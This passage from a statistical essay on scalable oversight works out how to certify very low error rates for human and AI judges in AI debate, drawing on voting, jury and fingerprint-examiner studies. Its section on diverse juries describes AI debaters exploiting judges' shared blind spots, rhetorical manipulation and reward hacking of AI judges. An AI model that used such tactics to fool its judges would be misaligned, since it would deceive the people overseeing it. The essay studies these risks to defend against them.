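An experimenter can avoid choosing ρ directly by asking how many careless judges the pool could contain. Suppose a share s of the pool errs on one judgment in ten and everyone else is perfect. A careless judge gets through 50 judgments without an error only 0.5% of the time, so an error-free result means the experiment almost certainly included no careless judges. But a sample of 60 judges would include none 5% of the time even if s were 4.9%. The error rate of the whole pool could then be 4.9% of 10%, or about 0.5%, which is five times the bound for 3,000 independent judgments.

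The bound depends on how high a careless judge's error rate can be. The table shows the largest share of careless judges consistent, at 95% confidence, with 60 judges each making 50 judgments without an error.

| Error rate of careless judges | Largest share of the pool | Error rate of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.3% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.26% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 0.49% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
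| 100% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

If no judge in the pool has an error rate above the value in the first column, the last column is a valid upper bound for any mixture of judges. If the experimenter assumes no such limit, the bound is 4.9%, and more judgments from the same 60 people cannot lower it.

The table also helps in choosing ρ. When a small minority of judges makes all the errors, ρ roughly equals that minority's error rate. In that case, assuming a ρ of 0.05 means assuming that the careless judges err about one time in 20. A judge who mixes up the two answer buttons would err far more often.

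### The beta-binomial model

The effective sample size is an approximation. The design effect describes variance, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls it a heuristic to put the effective sample size into a binomial formula as if it were a count of trials. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, in which each judge's error rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters

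a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The probability that one judge makes k errors in m judgments is then

C(m, k) · B(a + k, b + m − k) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. The model assumes that the experimenter draws judges at random from the pool, that a judge's error rate stays constant, and that the judgments are independent once that rate is fixed. It also assumes that the spread of error rates has the shape of a beta distribution.

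With no errors, the probability for one judge reduces to a product of m fractions,

b/(a + b) · (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) · … · (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

Raising the probability that one judge is error-free to the 60th power gives the probability that all 60 are. For ρ = 0.05 and m = 50, this probability is 5% when p is 0.20%, so the upper bound is 0.20%. If the pool error rate were 0.1%, all 60 judges would be error-free 22% of the time under this model, compared with 5% if the grouping is ignored.

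The same ρ can therefore lead to different bounds. The beta-binomial model gives 0.20%, and the effective sample size heuristic gives 0.34%. If a careless minority makes all the errors, the bound is 0.27%, the highest that any distribution with this ρ can produce. The heuristic's bound is higher than necessary in this case, and the beta-binomial bound is too low if the errors come from a few careless judges.

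### Judges and questions together

Judges differ in skill and questions differ in difficulty, so an experiment in which several judges answer each question has two overlapping groupings. A crossed-effects model represents both. For scores on a continuous scale, *How Far Are We?* (2026) writes each score as an overall average plus an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a residual. For judgments that are right or wrong, the usual version is

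log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + uⱼ + vᵢ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that judge j errs on question i, uⱼ is the judge's effect and vᵢ is the question's. The model assumes that both effects follow bell curves, that they are independent, and that the same questions are hard for everyone. A lawyer who finds definitions easy and arithmetic hard violates the last assumption, unless the model includes a further term for each pairing of judge and question.

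Suppose the typical log-odds of an error are −7, which is a probability of about 0.09%. A judge with an effect of +1 then has an error rate of 0.25% on a typical question and 1.8% on a question whose effect is +2.

For planning, a simpler formula is enough. Let m be the number of judgments per judge and k the number per question, let ρ_J be the correlation between judgments by one judge on different questions, and let ρ_Q be the correlation between different judges' answers to one question. If no judge sees the same question twice, the design effect is

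1 + (m − 1)ρ_J + (k − 1)ρ_Q.

Suppose both correlations are 0.05. If 60 judges answer 50 questions each and all 3,000 questions are different, k is 1 and the design effect is still 3.45. If all 60 answer the same 50 questions, the design effect rises to 6.40, the effective sample size falls to 469 and the zero-error bound rises to 0.64%. The correlation ρ_Q can be much higher when most judges make the same mistake on a question, and such shared mistakes also limit how much voting can reduce errors.

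Real debate experiments often mix these groupings. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, two or three participants usually read each story and the rest judged debates about it. Some questions had several debates, and the participants changed over time. The researchers found no clear sign that outcomes were more alike within a story or a question than overall. For debates between people, the variance of judge correctness was 0.13 overall, 0.15 within stories, and 0.15 within questions. But there were only 2.9 debates per story and 1.5 per question on average, too few to show a weak correlation.

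The conclusion can depend on which statistical model the experimenter fits. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) analyzed crowd workers' ratings of dialogues. In a model without rater effects, the estimated reliability of a single rating was zero for most of the qualities rated. In a crossed model, which accounts for some raters being stricter than others, averages over several raters were fairly reliable for some qualities, such as accuracy.

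### Modeling each judge with signal detection theory

A proposal for debate experiments would use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their tendency to favor one answer. Judges would rate the truth of every sub-claim in a debate and their confidence in each rating, so that one debate yields many small trials. The measure of ability is

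d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true sub-claims the judge accepts, F is the share of false ones the judge accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge who accepts 99% of true steps and 5% of false ones has a d′ of 2.33 + 1.64, or 3.97.

In this model, a judge who favors neither answer needs a high d′, 6.58, to keep both kinds of error at 0.05%. If the judge's criterion shifts half a standard deviation toward accepting claims, wrongful rejections fall to 0.008% but wrongful acceptances rise to 0.26%. An experimenter who measured only d′ would miss this change.

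When a judge makes no errors, H is 1, F is 0 and d′ is infinite. Researchers often avoid an infinite d′ by adding half a judgment to each count. For a judge who gets 25 true and 25 false steps right, this correction gives a d′ of 4.14, whether the judge's real error rate is 1% or 0.001%. Confidence ratings still provide some information, because they can show whether the judge hesitated. But using them to estimate an error rate near 0.05% requires assuming that the bell curves hold far out in their tails, where an experimenter would have almost no data.

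### Dividing a budget between judges, questions and repeats

Adding more judgments per judge soon helps very little. As this number grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of judges divided by ρ. For 60 judges and a ρ of 0.05, the limit is 1,200. Increasing the workload from 50 to 500 judgments per judge raises the total judgments from 3,000 to 30,000, but the effective sample size only from 870 to 1,156. Longer testing helps more under the beta-binomial model, because many judges are assumed to have very small error rates, which longer testing can reveal. The same increase in workload lowers that model's bound from 0.20% to 0.08%.

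Recruiting a new judge costs more than asking an existing one for another judgment. If a judge costs C_J to recruit and train and each judgment costs C_S, the number of judgments per judge that gives the most information for the money is

m = √( (C_J / C_S) · (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

With 30 minutes of training, one minute per judgment and a ρ of 0.1, the formula gives √(30 × 9), or about 16. The next table checks the formula against a zero-error test of a 0.05% threshold, assuming the worst judges err on one judgment in ten.

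| Judgments per judge | Judges | Total judgments | Hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,990 | 5,990 | 3,095 |
| 5 | 1,462 | 7,310 | 853 |
| 10 | 919 | 9,190 | 613 |
| 17 | 718 | 12,206 | 562 |
| 50 | 601 | 30,050 | 801 |
| 200 | 598 | 119,600 | 2,292 |

However many judgments each person makes, this test needs at least 598 judges.

Studies of human raters confirm that the number of people can be the limiting factor. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers rate how well emojis from eight AI systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. An analysis that treated these three people as the only raters of interest found significant differences in 19 of 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated them as a sample of possible raters, no difference was significant. They measured the reliability of the ranking as

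G = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sr²/n_r + σ_ps²/n_p + σ_psr²/(n_p n_r)),

where n_r is the number of raters and n_p the number of sentences. The terms σ² are the variances due to the systems (s), to raters' differing views of the systems (sr), to sentences that suit some systems better than others (ps), and to everything else (psr). Only more raters can shrink the term σ_sr²/n_r. With 290 sentences, reaching the conventional reliability of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

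In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between AI models using real human ratings. In data where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy when the simulation ignored who had rated what, but it took 2,500 when the simulation kept track.

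The best number of judges per question depends on the purpose. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, partly because disagreement between raters is of interest in their data. For measuring an error rate against reference answers, giving each judge new questions is usually better, since (k − 1)ρ_Q is zero when k is 1. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowd workers to check explanations of what parts of a neural network do, found that one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets. But if reference answers are expensive, an experimenter may have to reuse questions. Twenty judges per question with a ρ_Q of 0.05 would add 0.95 to the design effect.

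Some medical imaging studies also give each case to a single reader. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) calculated that four readers would need at least 640 images, or 160 each, to compare human performance with a computer model's. This used the readers' time efficiently, but four people are too few to certify a large pool. With a ρ of 0.05, their 640 readings would carry about as much information as 72 independent ones.

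Asking the same judge the same question again is the least useful way to spend the budget, except to measure how consistent the judge is. Among AI judges, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that differences between judges were about 13 times as large as differences between repeated runs of one judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the share of verdicts that changed between identical runs ranged from 0.13% for one AI judge to 5–10% for another. The advice to add judges before repeats should also hold for people, but these figures probably won't, because an AI judge can start each run afresh, while a person may remember the question and repeat the earlier answer.

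Experimenters who do use repeats have to state what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which mentions harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers cannot tell what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful. In a debate experiment with repeats, the write-up should include the numbers of judges, questions and repeats, and the assumed ρ.

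### Question types

Judges can have a low average error rate but a high rate on one type of question. In the next example, judges are very accurate at checking quotations and arithmetic but err on 2% of the steps where they must decide whether a piece of evidence is relevant.

| Type of step | Judge error rate | Share in the experiment | Share in debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 0.01% | 70% | 20% |
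| Arithmetic | 0.02% | 29% | 20% |
| Relevance of evidence | 2% | 1% | 60% |
| All steps | | 0.033% | 1.2% |

In the experiment, the pooled error rate is 0.033%, which meets a threshold of 0.05%. If debaters steer toward relevance questions, the error rate rises to 1.2%. The judgment calls on which Bowkis and colleagues expect even experts to disagree could also be a type of question that judges get wrong more often.

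A sample of 6,000 steps in the experiment's proportions would contain only 60 relevance steps. Judges who err on 2% of them would get all 60 right 30% of the time, and even a perfect score would give an upper bound of 4.9% for that type. To certify an error rate of at most 0.05% for each type, the experimenter needs 5,990 independent error-free judgments per type, or 17,970 for all three. If each judge handles ten steps of every type and ρ is 0.05, the number per type rises to about 8,690, from 869 judges. The same judges can take all three tests, and sharing them doesn't require a multiple-comparisons correction if every type has to pass.

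Bounding each question type separately also covers changes in the mix, as with false and true steps. If the error rate on every type is at most 0.05%, so is the rate for any mix of them. The guarantee fails if debaters find a type the experiment left out, or a harder kind of question within one of the types.

The experimenter should also fix the number of steps of each type in advance. When the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between Qiu's samples from a mathematics benchmark, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time. With the mix fixed, they contained it 99% of the time. A useful rule from the *KinyaMed* evaluation is to report no result for a category that has too few distinct sources for its threshold. The rule left 38 categories without a result.

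### Fatigue, practice and the choice of judges

Judges' error rates also change while they work. Suppose the rate is 0.02% in the first hour, 0.05% in the second, 0.1% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. An experiment with one-hour sessions could correctly certify that the rate is below 0.05%, but judges who worked for four hours would err on about 0.09% of steps on average. To account for fatigue, the test sessions have to be as long as the real ones. Experimenters should also randomize the order of questions, so that hard questions do not all come when judges are tired.

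Practice can make later judgments more accurate than earlier ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, participants reviewed debates that had gone wrong and discussed how to judge better. The researchers collected all the debates between AI systems later than many of the debates between people, so the judges' experience differed between the two. A certification test should start after training ends, and the resulting bound applies to people who have had the same training. If judges continue to receive feedback during the test, the result is an average over several stages of skill.

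Screening effectively removes a careless minority. Suppose that 5% of applicants err on one judgment in ten and the rest never err, so the pool's error rate is 0.5%. If applicants must first answer 50 questions without a mistake, only 0.5% of the careless ones pass. They make up 0.03% of the accepted judges, and the error rate falls to about 0.003%. The same test is much less effective against milder carelessness, since 61% of people who err on one judgment in a hundred would pass. It also misses people who concentrate during the screening and relax afterward. Because screening selects people partly for good luck, its results cannot count toward the certification test.

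A bound estimated from screened judges applies only to people who would pass the same screening. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports results for 21 human judges chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, so its results do not describe people in general. Judges' beliefs can also matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream beliefs gained more than three times as much accuracy as skeptical judges from reading a debate instead of a single adviser's arguments. A bound from a mostly mainstream pool might not hold for a more skeptical one.

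An AI developer can avoid much of the problem by using only the tested judges. If the 60 people in the experiment do all the judging and share it equally, no untested, careless judge can raise the error rate. As long as each judge's questions are independent random draws and nobody's error rate changes, 3,000 error-free judgments then support the original bound of 0.10%, however much the judges differ in skill. At one minute each, a million judgments would take each person about 280 hours. To cover a judge hired later, the developer would have to test that person separately or accept the weaker bound for the wider pool.

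## Random errors, systematic errors and voting

Two pools of judges can have the same error rate for different reasons. Suppose both err on 1% of judgments. In the slip pool, each judge has a 1% chance of getting any question wrong, for instance by misreading a word. In the blind-spot pool, all judges get the same 1% of questions wrong and never err on the rest. A majority vote over repeated judgments can correct slips, because they are random errors, which vary between judges or between attempts by one judge. Blind spots are systematic errors, which most judges make on the same question, so repeating the judgment reinforces the wrong answer.

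An experimenter who draws 10,000 questions at random and puts each to one judge will see about 100 errors from either pool. The count also varies between experiments in the same way for both pools, so the experimenter needs two judgments per question to tell them apart. In the slip pool, two judges are both wrong on about one of the 10,000 questions (1% of 1%, or 0.01%) and disagree on about 198 others. In the blind-spot pool, they are both wrong on about 100 questions and never disagree.

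With reference answers, the experimenter can save effort by asking a second judge only about the 100 questions that the first judges got wrong. In the slip pool, the second judge would get about one of them wrong, and in the blind-spot pool all 100. The share of errors that a second judge repeats is

p + ρ_Q(1 − p),

where p is the error rate and ρ_Q is again the correlation between judges on the same question. If the second judge repeats 11 of the 100 errors, ρ_Q is about 0.1.

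Real judges make both random and systematic errors. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Dearnaley suggests that some causes of human error have mostly random effects, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gives a rough idea of how common each kind is. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition, which other judges might share. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, which looks more like an individual mistake. But these categories can overlap, and they don't show how a second judge would have ruled.

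### The error of a majority vote

Let q be the share of the pool that would get a particular question wrong. If three judges from the pool vote independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

In the slip pool, q is 1% for every question, and a majority of three is wrong 0.03% of the time. In the blind-spot pool, q is 100% for one question in a hundred and zero for the others, so the majority is wrong on 1% of questions, just like a single judge. For any odd number of judges m, the probability of a wrong majority is

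Σ C(m, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summing from i = (m + 1)/2 to m.

Subtracting the three-judge formula from q gives the improvement over a single judge, q(1 − q)(1 − 2q), which is positive when q is below one half and negative when it is above. Repeating a debate many times therefore makes the usual verdict more likely to win the vote, whether that verdict is right or wrong. As a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions that most judges in the pool would get wrong.

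Each pool in the table has an average error rate of 1%.

| Where the errors fall | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of judges err on every question | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0% |
| 40% err on 2.5% of questions | 0.88% | 0.79% | 0% |
| 80% err on 1.25% of questions | 1.12% | 1.18% | 1.25% |
| All err on 1% of questions | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All err on 0.1% of questions, 0.9% on the rest | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

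A small correlation between judges' errors cancels much of the gain from voting. A majority of three is wrong whenever the first two judges are wrong, so its error rate is at least p² + ρ_Q p(1 − p). With p at 1% and ρ_Q at 0.05, this bound is 0.06%, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05%.

For larger panels, ρ_Q alone doesn't determine how much voting reduces the error rate. It is about 0.4 in the pool where 40% of judges err on 2.5% of questions, and a very large panel from that pool would never be wrong. It is also about 0.4 in a pool where every judge errs on the same 0.4% of questions and the remaining errors are slips, but no panel from that pool can have an error rate below 0.4%.

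Irving's post draws the same distinction for the procedure that consults the human oracle. Sampling enough answers overcomes noise, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to ask different questions. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question instead of taking a majority vote. This could help if the wording causes the mistake, since people who misread "Does the price include delivery?" may correctly answer "Can the supplier charge for delivery on top of the price?" Rephrasing wouldn't help people who are wrong about the law.

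### Questions and repeats in a certification test

If a debate protocol uses large panels, random slips hardly matter, and the experimenter must certify that the share of questions most judges get wrong is at most ε. Even if the experimenter knew how every judge in the pool would answer each question tested, certifying a share of 0.05% would require testing 5,990 different questions and finding none that most judges get wrong. Repeating questions gives more information about each one but doesn't reduce the number of different questions needed.

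An experimenter can run a zero-error test on a panel of fixed size by scoring each panel verdict as one judgment. The number of questions is the same for any panel size, but the number of individual judgments grows with the panel. These figures are for a threshold of 0.05%.

| Panel | Questions | Judgments | Slip pool passes | Blind-spot pool passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5,990 | 5,990 | almost never | almost never |
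| Majority of 3 | 5,990 | 17,970 | 17% | almost never |
| Majority of 5 | 5,990 | 29,950 | 94% | almost never |
| Majority of 7 | 5,990 | 41,930 | 99.8% | almost never |

If a pool's errors are slips, voting can therefore turn it from one that has no chance of passing into one that nearly always passes. However, repeated judgments of the same question cannot replace additional questions. If the experimenter spent 17,970 judgments on 1,797 questions with ten judges each, a perfect result would support an upper bound of only 0.17%. Even with voting, the grouping of judgments by judge weakens the bound for the wider pool if each person sits on many panels.

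When three judges decide by majority, the third has to vote only if the first two disagree. For the slip pool, this lowers the number of judgments from 17,970 to about 12,100.

The other shortcut repeats a question only when the first judge gets it wrong. Suppose the experimenter asks one judge each of 12,235 questions, then asks 20 more people every question that was misjudged. The pool passes if fewer than six of the 20 err on every repeated question. When at least half the pool would get a question wrong, the first judge errs with probability at least 50%, and at least six of the next 20 then err with probability at least 98%. The experiment therefore catches such a question at least 49% of the time. If these questions made up 0.05% of the total, only 5% of experiments would catch none of them. The slip pool would make about 122 errors in the first round, so the whole test would take about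 14,700 judgments. It needs more than 5,990 questions because a single judge can easily be right about a question that just over half the pool would get wrong.

### Panels of people

UK AISI's research agenda lists three methods as open questions: pooling human ratings, weighting them by confidence, and having raters discuss before they rate. Carro and colleagues tested versions of all three with people who had read debates about scientific and technological developments.

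The voting results came from people who had read the same debate in three experiments and whose judgments were afterward sorted into 72 groups of three, not from separately recruited juries. In half of the groups, most members had started with a correct general belief about the topic, and in the other half most had started with a false one, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Weighted voting gave more influence to judges who reported more confidence.

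In the discussion experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate, then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator present. In another experiment, each person exchanged arguments with two AI models instructed to defend opposite answers. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which are probably too narrow because they treat the groups or people as independent.

| Procedure | Number scored | Correct at the end | 95% interval |
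|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 62.5% | 51–73% |
| Weighted vote | the same 72 groups | 65.3% | 54–75% |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 62.2% | 54–70% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 57.1% | 48–66% |

Carro and colleagues report that the accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and that of weighted votes from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant, but they combine the effect of voting with the effect of debate. Comparing the votes with the answers of single judges who had also read the debate is a better way to measure what voting adds. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individuals answered correctly after reading the debate. If every question were equally hard and errors were independent, majorities of three would be right about 63% of the time. This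 is close to the observed 62.5%, but the interval is too wide to show that voting helped at all. Weighted voting produced the right answer in only two more groups than majority voting, 47 instead of 45.

The results for different starting beliefs are more informative about shared errors. Majority votes were right in 30 of 36 cases when most members had started with a correct general belief, but in only 15 of 36 when most had started with a false one. The debate had helped the groups that mostly started with a false belief, which had been right in only 7 of 36 cases before it, but most of their votes were still wrong.

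Discussion made little difference to accuracy. Of the 127 people who discussed a debate with one another, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 after it. Seven changed from the right answer to the wrong one and six did the reverse. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 on a scale of 100. Among the 105 people who discussed a debate with AI models, the number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which was not a significant change.

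### Panels of AI judges

Panels of AI models are cheaper to assemble than panels of people, and Carro and colleagues compared AI panels of three and seven judges. The larger panels had no significant advantage under any procedure. Majority votes were right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. Weighted votes were right 55.3% of the time with three and 62.1% with seven, but this larger difference was also not significant after correction for multiple tests.

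The design made it unlikely that larger panels would do better. All judges in the voting panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold either a true or a false general belief. Each panel had a majority of exactly one (two to one or four to three), and true-belief and false-belief majorities were equally common at both sizes. If an experimenter instead drew panels at random from a pool in which 60% held the true belief, that belief would have a majority in 65% of panels of three and 71% of panels of seven. We can therefore infer little about random juries from Carro and colleagues' result, but it clearly shows how a shared false belief affects a vote. With three judges, 95% of the true-belief majorities voted correctly, compared with 12% of the false-belief majorities.

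Requiring AI judges to agree was less accurate than counting their votes. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% after the debate to 44% after the discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Voting independently keeps one judge's mistake from spreading to the others.

Carro and colleagues built diverse panels by combining different models and giving them different demographic profiles. Discussion raised the share of correct judges from 58% to 64% in diverse panels of seven, but lowered it from 51% to 48% in panels of identical models. They changed the models and the profiles together, so either could explain the improvement. They did not test voting in diverse panels.

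Weighting votes by confidence could give errors more influence when the judges are AIs. People who were highly confident after a debate were right more often than others, but AI judges with a false belief were usually more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

Disagreement on a panel does not show which side is right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an AI jury for 60 debates that was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers could not check the jury's accuracy without reference answers, and they did not base their main findings on its verdicts.

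### Diverse juries against skilled persuasion

Judge hacking occurs when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce this risk. The paper also predicts that a jury of any size will preserve the error if its members share a bias. It leaves open how to calibrate jurors' confidence, how to choose a diverse jury, whether jurors should deliberate and whether to mix people with AI models.

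A simple example shows why diversity could help. Suppose that a pool contains equal numbers of lawyers, engineers and accountants, and that each profession always misjudges a different 1% of questions, with no overlap. The majority verdict of three lawyers would be wrong on 1% of questions. Three judges drawn at random from the pool would be wrong on 0.78% on average, since two or more may share a profession. A jury with one member from each profession would never be wrong, because at most one juror would err on any question. The benefit comes mainly from choosing jurors who err on different questions, and an experimenter can measure how much their errors overlap by giving all three professions the same questions.

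However, debaters will search for the overlap. Suppose two of the professions share a blind spot covering 0.01% of questions. A jury with one member from each would seem excellent on randomly chosen questions. But if dishonest debaters steered half of all debates into that blind spot, the jury would get those debates wrong. This is why, as Carro and colleagues report, Voudouris and co-authors consider it crucial to test a jury on the worst claims that debaters could bring to it. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment argued for fixed statements, so the experiment measured average performance.

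A debater gains nothing by deceiving one member of a three-member jury but wins by deceiving two, so training could automatically search for errors that the members share. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to concentrate errors where reviewers will miss them, and this expectation also applies when the reviewer is a jury. They also note that human researchers share biases and that AI models share training data and methods, so adding judges may add little independent evidence.

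Liu and colleagues' experiment on rhetoric is a small example of this kind of selection. Before showing their manipulated debates to people, they tested each one on six AI models of different families and sizes. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and moved none away, and otherwise generated a new version. The debates they kept produced the 8.6-point shift in human verdicts (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). Each person judged alone, so the experiment did not measure how a jury would vote.

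If a shift of this size affected all questions equally, a large jury would magnify it. Suppose a single judge chooses the honest side 55% of the time, and the dishonest side's rhetoric lowers this to 46.4%. The probability that a jury of 101 independent judges chooses the honest side then falls from 84% to 23%. A jury can outvote the members misled by rhetoric only if most of its members still choose the honest side.

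*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them. A jury offers some protection if a debater can reach only one juror, but all jurors usually read the same transcript.

Unanimity can be a warning sign when someone could influence the whole jury. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that by tradition acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. The standard theory of juries, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, assumes that judges receive independent evidence, so under that theory more votes for a verdict always make it more likely to be right.

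That can change if judges can be wrong together. Suppose that each of 23 judges independently accepts a true claim 90% of the time. For a false claim, a persuasive trick deceives all the judges in 10% of cases, and otherwise each judge independently accepts the claim 10% of the time. A unanimous vote to accept is then slightly more likely for a false claim (about 10%) than for a true one (about 9%). A vote of 21 to 2 for acceptance is strong evidence of truth, because true claims receive it 28% of the time and false ones almost never.

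An honest opponent can also defend against tricks by pointing them out before the jury votes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that models trained directly on an AI judge's rewards learned to fool the judge on mathematics tasks, and that adding an opponent reduced this. But *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports that debate was barely better than combining one AI judge's answers on several random selections of an image's pixels. In that task, much of the protection may have come from varying the evidence, which is also possible with a jury if its members see different parts of the material.

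Diverse juries are therefore most promising against blind spots that belong to one profession, culture or model family. The evidence that they resist skilled persuasion is much weaker, because nobody in these experiments trained debaters against a human jury and then measured the jury's mistakes. A certification test for a jury would have to do both, using questions from the trained debaters. If the debaters kept training after the test, they could find blind spots shared by the jurors that the test had missed.

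## What studies of fingerprint examiners show

Forensic scientists have measured rare human errors on a large scale by studying fingerprint examiners. An examiner compares a latent print, left unintentionally at a crime scene, with a print from a known person, and then identifies the two as coming from the same finger, excludes that possibility, or calls the comparison inconclusive. A false identification can help convict an innocent person, so courts want to know how often examiners make one. Researchers measure this with black box studies, in which examiners judge pairs of prints with known answers and nobody records how they reached their conclusions.

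### Two studies with known answers

In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified a latent print while investigating the Madrid bombing, and a review committee called for a test of examiners' accuracy. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large study, which the FBI helped fund. The study was open to all practicing latent print examiners, and 169 took part. Most volunteered, and employers encouraged or required the rest. The participants had a median of ten years' experience, and 83% were certified.

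The researchers knew which prints came from the same finger because they had collected them from 21 people under controlled conditions. They made 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of 580 million fingers for prints that resembled the latents. Each examiner judged about 100 pairs on a computer over several weeks and could not return to earlier ones.

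When examiners considered a latent good enough for an identification, they made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of different-finger pairs (0.15%). They wrongly excluded 450 of 5,969 same-finger pairs (7.5%). Although 85% of the examiners made at least one false exclusion, 65% of participants said they were unaware of having made one since their training.

Five examiners made the six false identifications, one of them making two. The other 164 made none, but each examiner did only about 24 of these comparisons. Someone with a false identification rate of 1% would make no errors in 24 comparisons 79% of the time, so the study could not show which examiners were reliable.

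The FBI later replaced its database with a larger one that has better search software and can find closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested whether this had led to more errors. They assigned each of 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints, 80 from different fingers and 20 from the same finger. The table gives both studies' results as shares of all pairs presented.

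| Examiner's answer | Same finger, 2011 | Same finger, 2025 | Different fingers, 2011 | Different fingers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 32.0% | 62.6% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| Exclusion | 5.3% | 4.2% | 71.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 33.5% | 17.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Latent of no value | 29.3% | 15.8% | 10.1% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. The rate in their sample was nearly twice the earlier rate, but one participant made 13 of the 23 false identifications, according to a podcast episode about the research, *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study* (2025). Without that participant, the rate would have been about 0.09%.

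### One upper bound, with and without grouping

If the 4,083 comparisons from 2011 were independent, the six false identifications would give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.29%. To allow for grouping by examiner, we need the intraclass correlation ρ. One way to estimate it is to find, for each false identification, the share of the same examiner's other different-finger comparisons that were also false identifications. Four examiners made one error each, so the share for those errors is zero. A fifth examiner made the other two, so the share for each is one in about 23. The average over all six errors is 2/(6 × 23), or 1.4%. Subtracting the overall error rate of 0.15% gives a ρ of about 0.013. The design effect is then 1.3, and the bound rises only to 0.32%.

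The same calculation gives a very different result for the later study. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports 11,394 different-finger responses, or about 73 per examiner. The table assumes that the ten remaining errors came from ten different people.

| Study | Errors | Judgments | Bound if independent | ρ | Design effect | Bound with grouping |
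|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6 | 4,083 | 0.29% | 0.013 | 1.3 | 0.32% |
| 2025 | 23 | 11,394 | 0.29% | 0.09 | 7.7 | 0.52% |

The later study has nearly three times as many judgments but a higher bound after accounting for grouping. Its count also includes latents of no value, which makes its error rate slightly lower than it would be if counted as in 2011. The low ρ in 2011 may have been partly luck. If one examiner in 156 is as error-prone as the outlier in the later study, a sample of 169 would include no such examiner about 34% of the time.

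Other analyses also find that grouping matters. In *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, Hendricks and Neumann (2019) simulated the 2011 study a million times, giving each simulated examiner their own error rates, and kept the rates that best reproduced the real results. The 95% interval for false identifications as a share of all different-finger pairs presented widened from 0.04–0.24% to 0–0.48%. The result depends partly on their prior assumptions about how much examiners differ, and their model leaves out the dependence between examiners who judged the same pair.

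*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) likewise found that a few of its 173 volunteers made most of the errors. It used the beta-binomial model to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.66% for bullets, with a 95% interval from 0.31% to 1.42%.

### Errors that examiners share

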